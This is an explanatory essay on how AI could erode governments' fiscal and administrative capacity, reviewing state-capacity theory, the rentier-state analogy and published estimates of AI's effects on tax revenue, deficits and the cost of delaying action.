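# Preserving State Capacity Before AI Reduces Governments' Ability to Act

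## What state capacity is and how AI could weaken it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, including raising revenue, administering programmes and enforcing law. Historians and political scientists have long used the idea to explain why some states can tax incomes and run courts across their whole territory while others with similar laws cannot. More recently, some writers have used it to describe a risk from artificial intelligence. They expect AI to take over much of the work that people now do for wages, and fear that it will by then also have reduced the money, staff and working agencies that governments need to deal with the consequences. If they are right, a government that waits for clear proof of the harm may no longer have the means to address it. Other writers dispute both the size of the threat and the claim that governments face a deadline for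 acting.

### Capacity and its measures

Much of the modern discussion starts from *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann 1984), which distinguishes two kinds of power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who could have anyone beheaded, but only if the person was within reach. Modern democracies have more infrastructural than despotic power. Their leaders cannot kill their opponents or seize their property, but they can assess and tax incomes at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850. State capacity is close to infrastructural power, and a state can have a great deal of it while groups outside the state set its goals.

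State capacity includes fiscal capacity, the ability to raise revenue and borrow on sustainable terms, and administrative capacity, which consists of staff, skills, data and working procedures. Each depends on the other, because a tax office needs auditors to collect revenue and the government needs revenue to pay them.

*The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) treats state capacity, which economists used to take for granted, as something a government has to build in advance. In each of the model's two periods, people can earn a fraction 1 − τ of their normal return in an informal sector that isn't taxed. If the tax rate t exceeds τ, they keep more by moving to the informal sector (1 − τ) than by staying in the formal economy (1 − t), so they move. The highest workable tax rate is therefore τ, which is the state's fiscal capacity. A government can raise τ for the second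 period by spending money in the first on tax administration and compliance monitoring. Legal capacity, meaning courts, judges and property registers, works in the same way. The two usually reinforce each other, because better contract enforcement allows more lending and larger incomes, which makes the power to tax worth more.

Two features of the model matter for AI. First, governments pay for investment in capacity out of current taxes, so a government short of revenue today can build less capacity for the future. Second, capacity never depreciates. Besley and Persson remark that allowing for depreciation would complicate the algebra without changing their results. That simplification is reasonable for explaining why some states build capacity and others do not, but depreciation is central to the concern that AI could weaken the capacity states already have.

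A government can be capable without doing good. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic, and separates the quality of execution from the quality of the aims. *What Is Governance?* (2012), an earlier essay in The American Interest, illustrates this with Singapore and Zimbabwe, which are both undemocratic but plainly not equally well run. By this standard, efficient concentration camp guards might count as better government than bribable ones, an uncomfortable implication that Fukuyama takes from the political scientist Bo Rothstein. The distinction is still useful here because AI might damage a state's ability to act, its reasons for acting well, or both.

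Measuring state capacity is harder than defining it. The most common measure is tax revenue as a share of GDP, because collecting taxes takes capacity and the revenue pays for more of it. But a low share may reflect choice. The United States, for example, showed in both World Wars that it could raise far more than it does in peacetime. When the share is high, the revenue may be wasted, or it may come from oil or foreign aid, which are weak evidence of a state's ability to tax its own people. Fukuyama suggests that resource income arguably should not count. Similarly, a government that collected large sums from a handful of AI companies would score well even if its ability to tax everyone else had deteriorated.

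Staff qualifications are another common measure of state capacity. Fukuyama credits better-trained staff with part of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the debt crises of the 1980s. However, a qualification at entry does not show whether an official's skills have kept up with technology, and a well-qualified bureaucracy may still be poor at getting things done. National averages also hide differences between agencies, such as the "islands of excellence" in Brazil's federal government.

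Delivery audits, which check whether services reach people and with what results, seem to be the most direct test of state capacity, but Fukuyama rejects output measures altogether because results depend on the society as well as the state. The Coleman Report on American schools in the 1960s, for instance, found that families and friends affected pupils' results much more than what the public sector put in. Social Europe's *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* argues that institutions measure themselves by their output, which AI keeps up while human skill decays. This is an argument, not a finding, but it suggests that an audit would have to test the agency with the AI system switched off.

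### The governance window

The governance window for a measure is the period in which a government can still adopt it and carry it out at acceptable cost. *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, which analyzes AI-driven economic decline in stages, describes a similar idea. It places the best moment to intervene at the second stage, "when problems are visible but corrective resources still exist". That moment may never occur, because the resources could run out before the problems become visible. Winter and Bullock raise a similar concern in *Radical Optionality*, warning that governments that start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

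Political scientists use a similar phrase, "policy window", for something else. In John Kingdon's account of policymaking, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise, problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop in separate streams, and a policy window is the often brief chance to join them. Kingdon compared it to the launch window of a space flight. A passage quoted in *Policy Windows* explains that a mission that misses its window must wait until the alignment is right again. When a policy window closes, attention and political will fade, but the government keeps its means to act, such as its tax inspectors. A governance window closes because the government has lost those means, and they do not return on a cycle as a launch alignment does.

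Political will and state capacity can easily exist at different times. A fiscal crisis might finally produce the votes for a new tax after the revenue authority has lost the staff to collect it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* uses "state capacity" more loosely, for the problem that regulation takes years and AI moves faster. Quicker procedures would help with that, but they would do nothing for a state that had run out of money.

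*The Secular Decline of the American State* (Sitaraman, 2025) argues that lost state capacity is hard to recover because a government can quickly dismiss experts and outsource their work, but cannot quickly hire people with decades of specialised experience or bring privatised functions back in-house. This is an example of what economists call hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause has gone, so reversing it is harder than preventing it. Explicit models of delay are needed to estimate how much harder, and how soon it might be too late to prevent the loss.

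### Three ways AI could narrow the window

The most discussed risk is that AI could erode the tax base, the income, spending or wealth that a government taxes. Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. If AI does more of the work, the labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) falls and more income arrives as profit. Some of that profit would be AI rent, a return above the normal competitive level that goes mainly to the owners of leading models. Profits are easier than wages to move across borders, and many countries tax them more lightly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, count this erosion among the main economic risks of AI and propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. In Besley and Persson's terms, national income could grow while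 τ shrank, because more of the income would take forms the tax authority could not reach. Growth might still more than make up for the lost revenue, but that has to be estimated.

Agencies lose staff and skill more slowly. An agency that gives its casework to AI needs fewer junior officials, and those who stay get less practice in judging difficult cases. Some years later it may have nobody fit to promote, or nobody able to tell when the system is wrong. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) identifies the automation of officials' discretionary decisions as one of the main ways very capable AI would change government. Discretion matters because, as Fukuyama argues, a highly professional bureaucracy works best when it has considerable room to use its own judgement. But Sitaraman lists fifteen forces behind the decline of the American state, several of them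 decades old, so an agency that adopts AI and loses its experts may have lost them for other reasons.

AI may also increase administrative capacity, perhaps greatly. Bullock and colleagues consider this a danger in its own right. AI could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state with unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", which loses legitimacy and control to private actors equipped with the same technology. But better tools do not improve government unless it has the administrative capacity to use them. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud-detection system in a tax department. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the flags.

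The last way AI could weaken state capacity is by making governments depend on systems they do not control. The state moved first in developing the internet, while private capital held back. IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* recounts that machine learning showed commercial promise early, and that a few technology firms held the data and talent, and eventually the computing power. Governments are therefore largely customers for AI. The medieval European state was in a similar position. Mann describes it as weak in both kinds of power, governing mostly indirectly through infrastructure that independent magnates, clerics and towns provided and controlled. If a modern government's benefit payments ran on a supplier's model, the government would keep the authority to decide who gets what, but its ability to carry out those decisions would depend partly on the supplier's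 prices and terms. Backups and alternative suppliers might reduce that dependence, but how far they can do so is a separate problem.

These channels could reinforce one another. A ministry with less revenue has a reason to replace staff with purchased AI, and with fewer expert staff it is less able to bargain with the seller or administer a new tax on the seller's profits.

### Whether states would still have reason to serve their citizens

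AI could weaken a state's motives for serving its citizens as well as its means of doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. Voting gives citizens explicit control over government, but the paper argues that states also serve citizens partly because they cannot function without them. States need the taxes that citizens pay out of their earnings, so they gain from having an educated and productive population. They need people to serve in the army and the police, and those people may refuse an order. They also need people to draft, interpret and apply the law. If AI supplied the revenue, the force and the legal work, all of these reasons would weaken, even if elections continued.

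A state might therefore keep its capacity but lose interest in using it for the public. Taxing AI companies heavily and paying the proceeds to people who have lost their wages could solve the revenue problem but make this loss of interest worse. Kulveit and colleagues regard such redistribution as shifting the burden, because citizens come to rely on the state for their income while the state relies less on them.

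Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil, which scholars call rentier states, as evidence that states behave this way. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the concept to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. Mahdavy observed that governments receiving large payments from abroad could expand without taxing their citizens, which gave them independence from those citizens. Later writers reversed the American revolutionary slogan to "no representation without taxation". The online essay *The Intelligence Curse* takes the comparison furthest, arguing that AI would be worse than oil because it does not run out and could also replace the people who administer and defend the state.

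The main objection is that well-run, resource-rich democracies exist. Norway is the standard example, and Smith and Waldner add the United States and Canada, which relied considerably on resource revenues to industrialise and stayed democratic. Even autocracies differ enormously, so oil money evidently does not determine what a government does with it. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109.

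The statistical literature is no more settled. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse had existed since about 1980, after governments in developing countries captured oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. In a review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption. Smith and Waldner believe that any political curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

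On this record, oil looks like a risk whose effect depends heavily on a country's institutions. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent, largely honest bureaucracy before it found oil, which is a reason not to be fatalistic about AI and to secure institutions early. But Norway offers only limited reassurance. According to The Intelligence Curse, oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, so the state has still needed its citizens' work and taxes. No country has yet tested what happens when a state needs neither. Oil income in a rentier state also goes straight to the government, whereas AI rent goes first to private companies, often foreign ones. A government without the capacity to tax those companies would have neither the money nor its citizens' contributions.

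*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* responds more directly to the demand for early action. It accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no value, but expects power to concentrate in a few people, with humans still in control. Because the process would be gradual, it argues, people can respond once it is under way, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. This is a good reason not to act on guesses. However, it assumes that governments will still have the means to respond, which may well be true but is the point in dispute. The essay's remark that humans could easily tax AI earnings at more than 50% rests on the same assumption.

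Anyone planning protective measures therefore has to estimate first the size of the threat to revenue and spending, and then the harm delay would do, because a small or easily reversible loss would justify little. These estimates help governments choose between acting now, waiting, and writing automatic triggers into law. Next come savings and room to borrow, which give governments time for the slower work of changing what they tax. Governments have to invest in the civil service at the same time, because officials must run whatever legislators adopt, and backup bodies and suppliers protect functions that might otherwise fail together. Rebuilding comes last, where protection came too late or never came.

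## Estimating how AI changes tax revenue and public spending

AI will change government spending as well as tax revenue, and both affect whether growth makes up for an eroding tax base. The primary deficit, which is government spending excluding interest on debt, minus revenue, accounts for both. A finance ministry can use a few published statistics and some much less certain assumptions about AI to estimate how AI would change this deficit.

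### The deficit equation

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, set out the arithmetic for countries that pay for services such as health care and education out of taxes. In simpler symbols than theirs, the primary deficit b is

b = E − wL − k(1 − L) − c(1 − E) − r

Every term is a share of value added, which is the economy's output minus the inputs used up in producing it, and is slightly less than GDP. E is spending on public services. L is the labour share and w is the tax rate on labour income, so wL is the revenue from taxing wages. The rest of national income, 1 − L, goes to owners of capital, who pay tax on it at rate k. Households consume what public services do not use, 1 − E, and pay consumption tax on it at rate c. The remainder, r, is other taxes minus both cash transfers, such as pensions, and any remaining spending.

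If tax rates and r stay as they are, AI can change the deficit only by changing E or L:

Δb = (1 + c)ΔE − (w − k)ΔL

In the first term, extra public services add to spending and also leave less private consumption to tax. The second term is the erosion of the tax base. For each point of income that moves from workers to owners of capital, the government loses the difference between the tax rates on labor and capital income, so a country that taxed both equally would lose no revenue from this shift.

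Suppose a country taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and has no other taxes. If labour's share of income falls from 60% to 55%, tax revenue falls from 32% of income (24% from labour and 8% from capital) to 31% (22% from labour and 9% from capital), because the five points of income that moved to capital are taxed at half the rate.

Now suppose the same wave of automation raises output by 12%, from 100 to 112. Revenue rises from 32 to 34.7, which is 31% of the new output. The government collects about 8.5% more money but a smaller share of the economy. Output growth of only 3.2% would keep revenue level. Whether the 12% growth leaves the government better off depends on spending, as the table shows for a country that starts with a balanced budget.

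| | Before | After, spending unchanged | After, spending grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 112 | 112 |
| Revenue | 32 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| Spending | 32 | 32 | 35.8 |
| Balance | 0 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

### Estimates for Europe

Bastani and colleagues replace these round numbers with data for the 27 EU countries in 2023, when the average tax rate was 37% on labour income and about 20% on capital income. Their model economy has a private sector and a public-service sector, which both produce output by completing many small tasks. Capital, which includes AI systems, can do some of these tasks, and AI increases that share. Only people can do the rest. In the benchmark scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, the share that capital can do rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20%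 less than before. For comparison, the labour share of the world's companies fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012.

The effect on the deficit depends on how much the government provides. If it provides as much health care, schooling and other services as households would choose if they paid the cost themselves, the deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added, even though output grows by 12%. Nearly all of this rise (0.79 points) comes from the tax base, because the labour share falls by about 4.5 points and the gap between the tax rates is 17.4 points. The rise in the deficit is about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

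The remaining 0.09 points come from Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in the rest of the economy, wages rise everywhere, including in schools and hospitals that still need about as many people as before. This makes public services more expensive relative to other goods. The effect is small here because wages rise by only 2.8% and the relative cost of public services by 1.5%. It would be larger if people wanted to spend a growing share of their income on health care as they got richer, a possibility Bastani and colleagues leave out of the benchmark.

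If the government instead holds services fixed, with the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before, the deficit falls by 1.54 points. The tax base still erodes, slightly more than in the first case, but spending on services shrinks enough relative to the economy to outweigh the loss. However, private consumption grows by 17% in this scenario while public services do not grow. A government might keep services fixed for a few years, but probably not for as long as such growth would take. Alternatively, services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, compared with the 11.3% that households would want.

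In the model, automating public services faster slightly increases the deficit if services keep pace with demand. The deficit rises by 0.83 points with no automation in public services, and by 0.92 points when they are automated as much as the private sector. Automation makes the services cheaper to provide, but all of the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed less, and the extra growth raises demand for services. AI that makes teachers or doctors more productive without replacing them lowers the deficit.

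The results differ considerably between countries, mainly because the gap between the two tax rates varies. The gap is about 7 points in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where the deficit rises by 0.41 and 0.42 points, and 29 points in Slovakia, where it rises by 1.43. France (0.59) and Germany (0.86) are in between. Some of these figures depend heavily on how self-employed people's income is classified. Greece has the second-largest increase, at 1.38 points, but drops to twenty-third when Bastani and colleagues count two-thirds of this income as wages instead of profit. A ministry in a country with many self-employed workers should therefore run the calculation both ways.

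Foreign ownership matters more than any of these factors. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, and each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether or not services keep up with demand. The new profits leave the country, so the government can tax neither the income nor the spending it would have funded. If the government taxes capital income where the capital is used, the deficit rises by only 0.8 points when services keep up with demand and 0.2 points when they are fixed. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, the right to tax those profits may be worth more than any change in the tax rate.

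Some of the model's simplifications overstate the harm from AI, and others understate it. The benchmark overstates it by assuming that pensions and other cash benefits, which amount to 17.6% of value added, grow as fast as the economy. If the law links them to prices instead, they fall by 2.0 points relative to value added, or by 1.5 points if it links them to wages. Either drop more than cancels the 0.87-point increase, but pensioners fall behind as the economy grows. The model understates the harm by assuming full employment, so everyone whose task goes to a machine finds other work. The government therefore loses no income tax to unemployment and pays no extra benefits.

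*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. The simulation accounts for displaced workers, the shift from wages to profits, profits that go to companies headquartered abroad, and benefits that reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which produce no taxable income. In the most favourable scenario, cumulative tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat. In the least favourable, it falls by up to 15%, or by up to 28% after subtracting what Ieong and colleagues consider relatively modest support for displaced workers.

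OECD countries collect about a third of GDP in tax on average, so a 15% shortfall would be around 5% of GDP, well above even the 2.9 points that Bastani and colleagues find with foreign-owned capital. Ieong and colleagues do not present the figures as predictions, and they provide an interactive simulator for testing other assumptions. The wide range is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that a ministry's estimate will depend largely on its assumptions about unemployment and foreign profits.

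### Growth and debt in the United States

American estimates tend to be more optimistic, partly because they include faster growth over longer periods. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from the projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. It adds four scenarios for AI, assuming that Congress does not change its policies. Productivity in the table means total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

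| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains shared in proportion | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth of earners | 49% of GDP lower |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth of earners | About 49% of GDP lower |
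| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

AI improves the budget in every scenario, but debt would still rise, to between 126% and 136% of GDP. The third figure is the least informative because Dynan and colleagues did not estimate it separately. They assumed that people who keep their jobs make up for the lost work, and left out the extra benefits that jobless people would claim.

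Inequality helps the budget in the second scenario because the top fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households. The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth but no further improvement in debt, because all the new income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on capital income is only 15%, after allowing for deferral and evasion. If workers in the top fifth shared in the new income, debt would be lower than projected by 94% of GDP, and below today's level. The shift from labour to capital removes about half of the benefit to the budget.

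Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. By law, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which pays for most of the federal government's own agencies, falls in the calculation from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Congress has not shown such restraint in the past, as non-defence discretionary spending has had no trend relative to GDP for six decades. The American forecast is thus similar to the European case with fixed services, and its improvement depends on the same doubtful spending restraint.

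Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects even less relief. He told The News that AI would have a tiny effect on US debt within a decade. He points out that new Social Security claims rise with average wages, and that the government's other labour costs would rise too.

The effect on revenue is easier to see over a shorter period. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarises estimates by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab. With rapid AI growth and a falling labour share, federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above CBO's projection. If the labour share stayed at its 2026 level, the gain would be roughly twice as large. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that revenue would hardly change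 with slow growth. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, which Harici notes is about ten times the $216 billion gain.

Support for people who lose their jobs would use up some of this money. In an earlier Yale estimate, described by the Washington think tank Third Way, AI reduces the annual deficit by 1.6% of GDP under favourable assumptions, but by only 0.8% after counting labour market disruption and spending on displaced workers. Reason (2026) estimates that support would cost between 15% and 40% of all the new tax revenue. At 25%, that would be about $250 billion a year by 2036. Adding a universal payment of $3,000 a year or more would bring the total to more than 100% of the new revenue.

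The effect on tax revenue also depends on which workers lose their jobs. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) summarises research at RAND, an American policy institute, which estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and other highly paid workers would lose the most. Because they pay much more tax than average, this would reverse the inequality effect in Dynan and colleagues' second scenario, in which high earners gain from AI. Nobody knows yet which estimate is closer to the truth, but a ministry can calculate how much of its revenue comes from the occupations most exposed to AI.

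Price and Suresh (2026) explain in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* that tax revenue also depends on the price of AI. If a few companies control the best systems and charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits. The government can tax these profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If many companies sell AI at close to cost, competition pushes down the price of what AI produces. Consumers benefit, but the lost wages do not become taxable profits, and falling prices make existing debts harder to repay. Most proposals for taxing AI rent assume that a few companies will charge monopoly prices.

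### Revenue in dollars and revenue relative to demands

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes new taxes on technology, believes the concern is overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue fell in dollars. It starts with a labour share of 57%, revenue of $4.7 trillion and a 17% tax rate on labour. In the first year, growth alone would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion, so the labour share would have to drop to about 52% to cancel the increase. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. Over the last 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year.

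ITIF's arithmetic is correct, and it rules out the most alarming scenario, in which a moderate shift from wages to profits leaves the American government severely short of money. The estimate is also conservative in one respect, because ITIF subtracts the lost tax on wages without adding any tax on the extra profits.

In another respect the test is too easy. ITIF's figures imply growth of a little over 4% a year. The Financial Express reports that the Federal Reserve puts the economy's potential growth at around 2%, so ITIF's figures must include inflation, which raises the government's costs as well as its receipts. With 2% growth, the same formula gives a threshold of about 39% after ten years instead of 21%. That would still be an enormous fall by historical standards, but no longer a nearly absurd one.

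More importantly, ITIF compares revenue with the previous year's revenue, not with the spending the government will have to cover. In ITIF's own one-year example, the government collects about $200 billion less than it would have if the labour share had stayed the same. Bastani and colleagues would agree that receipts rise in absolute terms, but they argue that receipts grow more slowly than the economy, so a deficit opens if spending grows as fast as the economy. Most of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from this difference in what they compare revenue with, so both could be right about the same country in the same year.

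Which comparison is better depends on the question. A government that only wanted to keep its present tax inspectors, judges and benefit offices would need revenue to keep up with public-sector wages. In the European benchmark, these wages rise by 2.8% while output grows by 12%, so the government could easily afford to keep them. On these estimates, AI threatens state capacity by increasing competition for public money, not by making that capacity unaffordable. If voters expect health care and pensions to keep up with rising private incomes, and displaced workers need support, a finance minister under pressure may well cut the tax office's budget before cutting hospital budgets.

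Revenue could still fall in absolute terms where growth is weak. *AI Meets Trade* projects that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in OECD and G20 economies over the next decade, depending on the country. At the bottom of that range, AI would make an economy only about 1% larger after ten years. The country in the worked example above needed 3.2% to make up for a five-point fall in the labour share, so with a 1% gain its revenue would fall. But a country that gained so little from AI would probably not lose five points of labour share unless its workers were competing with AI-intensive imports.

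The other disagreement is a factual one about what happens to displaced workers. ITIF expects most of them to move into new occupations, as they have after earlier technological changes. The studies that Dynan and colleagues review suggest that the economy as a whole adjusts this way, but that the displaced workers themselves often don't. A decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Employment generally recovered in places exposed to competition from Chinese imports in the 2000s, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour markets. A finance ministry may therefore see revenue from wage taxes recover within some years while the cost of supporting the original workers persists.

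Finally, AI could help governments collect more of their existing taxes. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimates that better compliance could add up to 1.3% of GDP to revenue in countries with weak enforcement (Fortune, 2026). That is more than the entire deficit increase in the European benchmark. However, these countries would first have to pay for the digital systems, and many are short of money.

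### Current figures and indicators to watch

The latest labour share statistics do not settle these questions because they are from 2023, too early to reflect much use of AI. By ITIF's measure, the American labour share was 57% that year, at the bottom of the 57% to 64% range in which it has mostly stayed since the 1950s. In the EU, employees received about 52% of value added. ITIF and Bastani and colleagues still based calculations on these figures in 2026.

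More recently, American companies' pre-tax profits grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). If companies paid the full statutory rate of 21% on that increase, it would bring in about $250 billion. Such growth would be expected early in a shift of income towards capital, but it can also happen in an ordinary boom, and the labour share would fall only if wages lagged behind.

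Estimates of how much US federal revenue depends on wages differ. Price and Suresh calculate that 84% of it came from individual income and payroll taxes in 2024, while Wenger puts the share from labour at two-thirds. The lower figure is probably the better measure of dependence on wages, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance contributions made up 42% of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

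A ministry that wants earlier warning than the labour share can give should watch a few things that match the terms of the deficit equation:

- Income tax and social contributions that employers withhold from wages, relative to GDP. Tax offices receive these continuously, so they should show a change long before the national accounts do.
- Employment, hours and pay in the best-paid white-collar occupations, which contribute a disproportionate share of revenue.
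- Company profits, and the tax that companies actually pay on them.
- Payments to foreign suppliers of AI, along with the share of domestic profits that goes to foreign owners.
- The cost of public services relative to other prices, and signs of unmet demand such as hospital waiting lists.
- The number of people who have been out of work for more than six months, and what the government spends on them.

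None of these is strong evidence by itself, because a recession also reduces wage taxes and raises unemployment. But a recession usually reduces profits too. Rising output and profits alongside falling wage-tax receipts relative to GDP would therefore point to AI rather than an ordinary downturn, especially if the decline in receipts is greatest in occupations that use AI most. If competition drives AI's price down to cost, as in Price and Suresh's second case, profits might never rise, and the ministry would have to look for falling prices instead.

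## Estimating what delay costs

Most estimates so far suggest that AI would strain public budgets but not empty them. A government that expects a moderate loss might reasonably wait and see, unless waiting makes the loss harder to repair. Harm always accumulates during a delay, but the delay closes a governance window only where hysteresis is strong enough that the remedy becomes far more expensive or stops working.

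Suppose a tax office loses 8% of its skilled capacity each year and can later rebuild at 3% a year. After five years of inaction, it has 66% of its original capacity and needs about 14 years to recover. After ten years, it has 43% and needs about 28 years. If it could rebuild at 8% a year, recovery would take about 5 and 11 years, and waiting would be much less worrying. The speed of rebuilding matters as much as the speed of loss. Yet the published models of a closing window describe the loss in some detail and mostly leave out the rebuilding.

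### Remedies that run out together

Jaffar Humayoon's *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies* makes the most general case. It is a conceptual paper without data, posted on Futurium, a discussion forum run by the European Commission. It describes nine feedback loops. In the first, firms cut jobs or never create them, wages and consumer spending fall, and firms respond to weaker sales by automating more. In another, households borrow to keep up their spending until defaults rise and banks restrict credit. The loop most relevant to state capacity starts with falling revenue from taxes on wages. Governments save money by automating administration and cutting staff, public services get worse, and voters lose trust in government and become less willing to support reform.

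Other loops involve dependence on foreign AI, schooling that trains people for work AI can do, unequal access to the remaining skilled jobs, energy costs, and governments' habit of treating symptoms. The last of the nine describes what happens when the others run at the same time and each uses up the resource that would have corrected another. For example, a government with sound finances can rescue its banks, and healthy banks can lend to a government that is short of revenue, but neither can help the other if both get into trouble within a few years of each other.

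Humayoon divides the decline into six stages.

| Stage | Condition of the economy | Means of response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Efficiency | High productivity gains, limited job losses | All intact |
| 2. Stress build-up | Faster job losses, with household debt hiding weak incomes | Public finances, credit and state capacity still work |
| 3. Propagation | Tighter credit, worsening public services | Little time left to set money aside |
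| 4. Compounding | Measurably weak demand, fragmented politics | Restricted credit |
| 5. Correction under severe pressure | Government activity has little effect | Only large programmes funded in advance |
| 6. Stabilisation | Lasting low growth and high inequality | Institutions work within tight limits |

Humayoon argues for acting at stage 2 because of what the paper calls the redistribution paradox. A basic income, a robot tax and a public jobs programme all depend on taxable income, which the loops shrink. A government that waits until people badly need support will no longer be able to pay for it, so it has to set the money aside beforehand.

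The paradox is strongest for a government that taxes only wages and consumption. In a forum reply, Humayoon writes that Europe's fiscal capacity contracts at the same rate as labour income. In the previous section's worked example, though, labour's share of income fell by about 8% but revenue fell by only 3% relative to output, because the government also taxed profits.

The paradox holds in full only if taxable income shrinks. That could happen if owners of capital neither spent nor invested their profits, if the profits left the country untaxed, or if unemployment caused a long slump. Foreign ownership is the most plausible of these causes, and it produced the largest deficits in Bastani and colleagues' European estimates. But a government would need evidence that one of them was under way before concluding that it would soon be unable to afford any remedy.

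It would also struggle to tell which stage it had reached, because at stage 2 household debt is still hiding the problems. The proposed indicators include the wage share of GDP, household debt relative to income, and the ratio of consumption-tax revenue to the spending needed to support demand. Humayoon says which way each should move but gives no thresholds between stages, so even a ministry with perfect statistics could not identify its stage. The order of events may differ between countries. The same reader pointed out that Europe's reliance on labour taxes and its slow administration predate AI, and that South Korea and China coordinate industrial change more closely. Humayoon agreed that the loops would unfold differently in countries that had reformed their industry, taxes and education together.

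### The same tax, introduced later

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of delay. It simulates 2,000 households in an economy where robots and AI take over a growing share of tasks. Wealth concentrates because some households persistently earn higher returns on it than others. Wossnig introduces the same wealth tax at different dates and compares inequality at the end of each run. Later taxes leave more inequality, and the extra inequality grows faster than the delay. In a related experiment, deeper automation makes wealth concentrate faster. Wossnig concludes that the window for low-cost intervention narrows as automation deepens.

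It is unclear how far this result comes from the current model. That model is the third version, which Wossnig built to answer serious criticisms of the first. In the first version, nobody avoided the wealth tax or moved money abroad to escape it, and a formula imposed on the economy made wealth concentrate. Wossnig notes that two of the three charts in the part on timing come from earlier runs, but does not say which two. The timing result is also missing from the table of findings for the third version and from the list of conclusions Wossnig considers most reliable. Wossnig says the result holds across versions of the model, but describes only the shape of the penalty, not its size.

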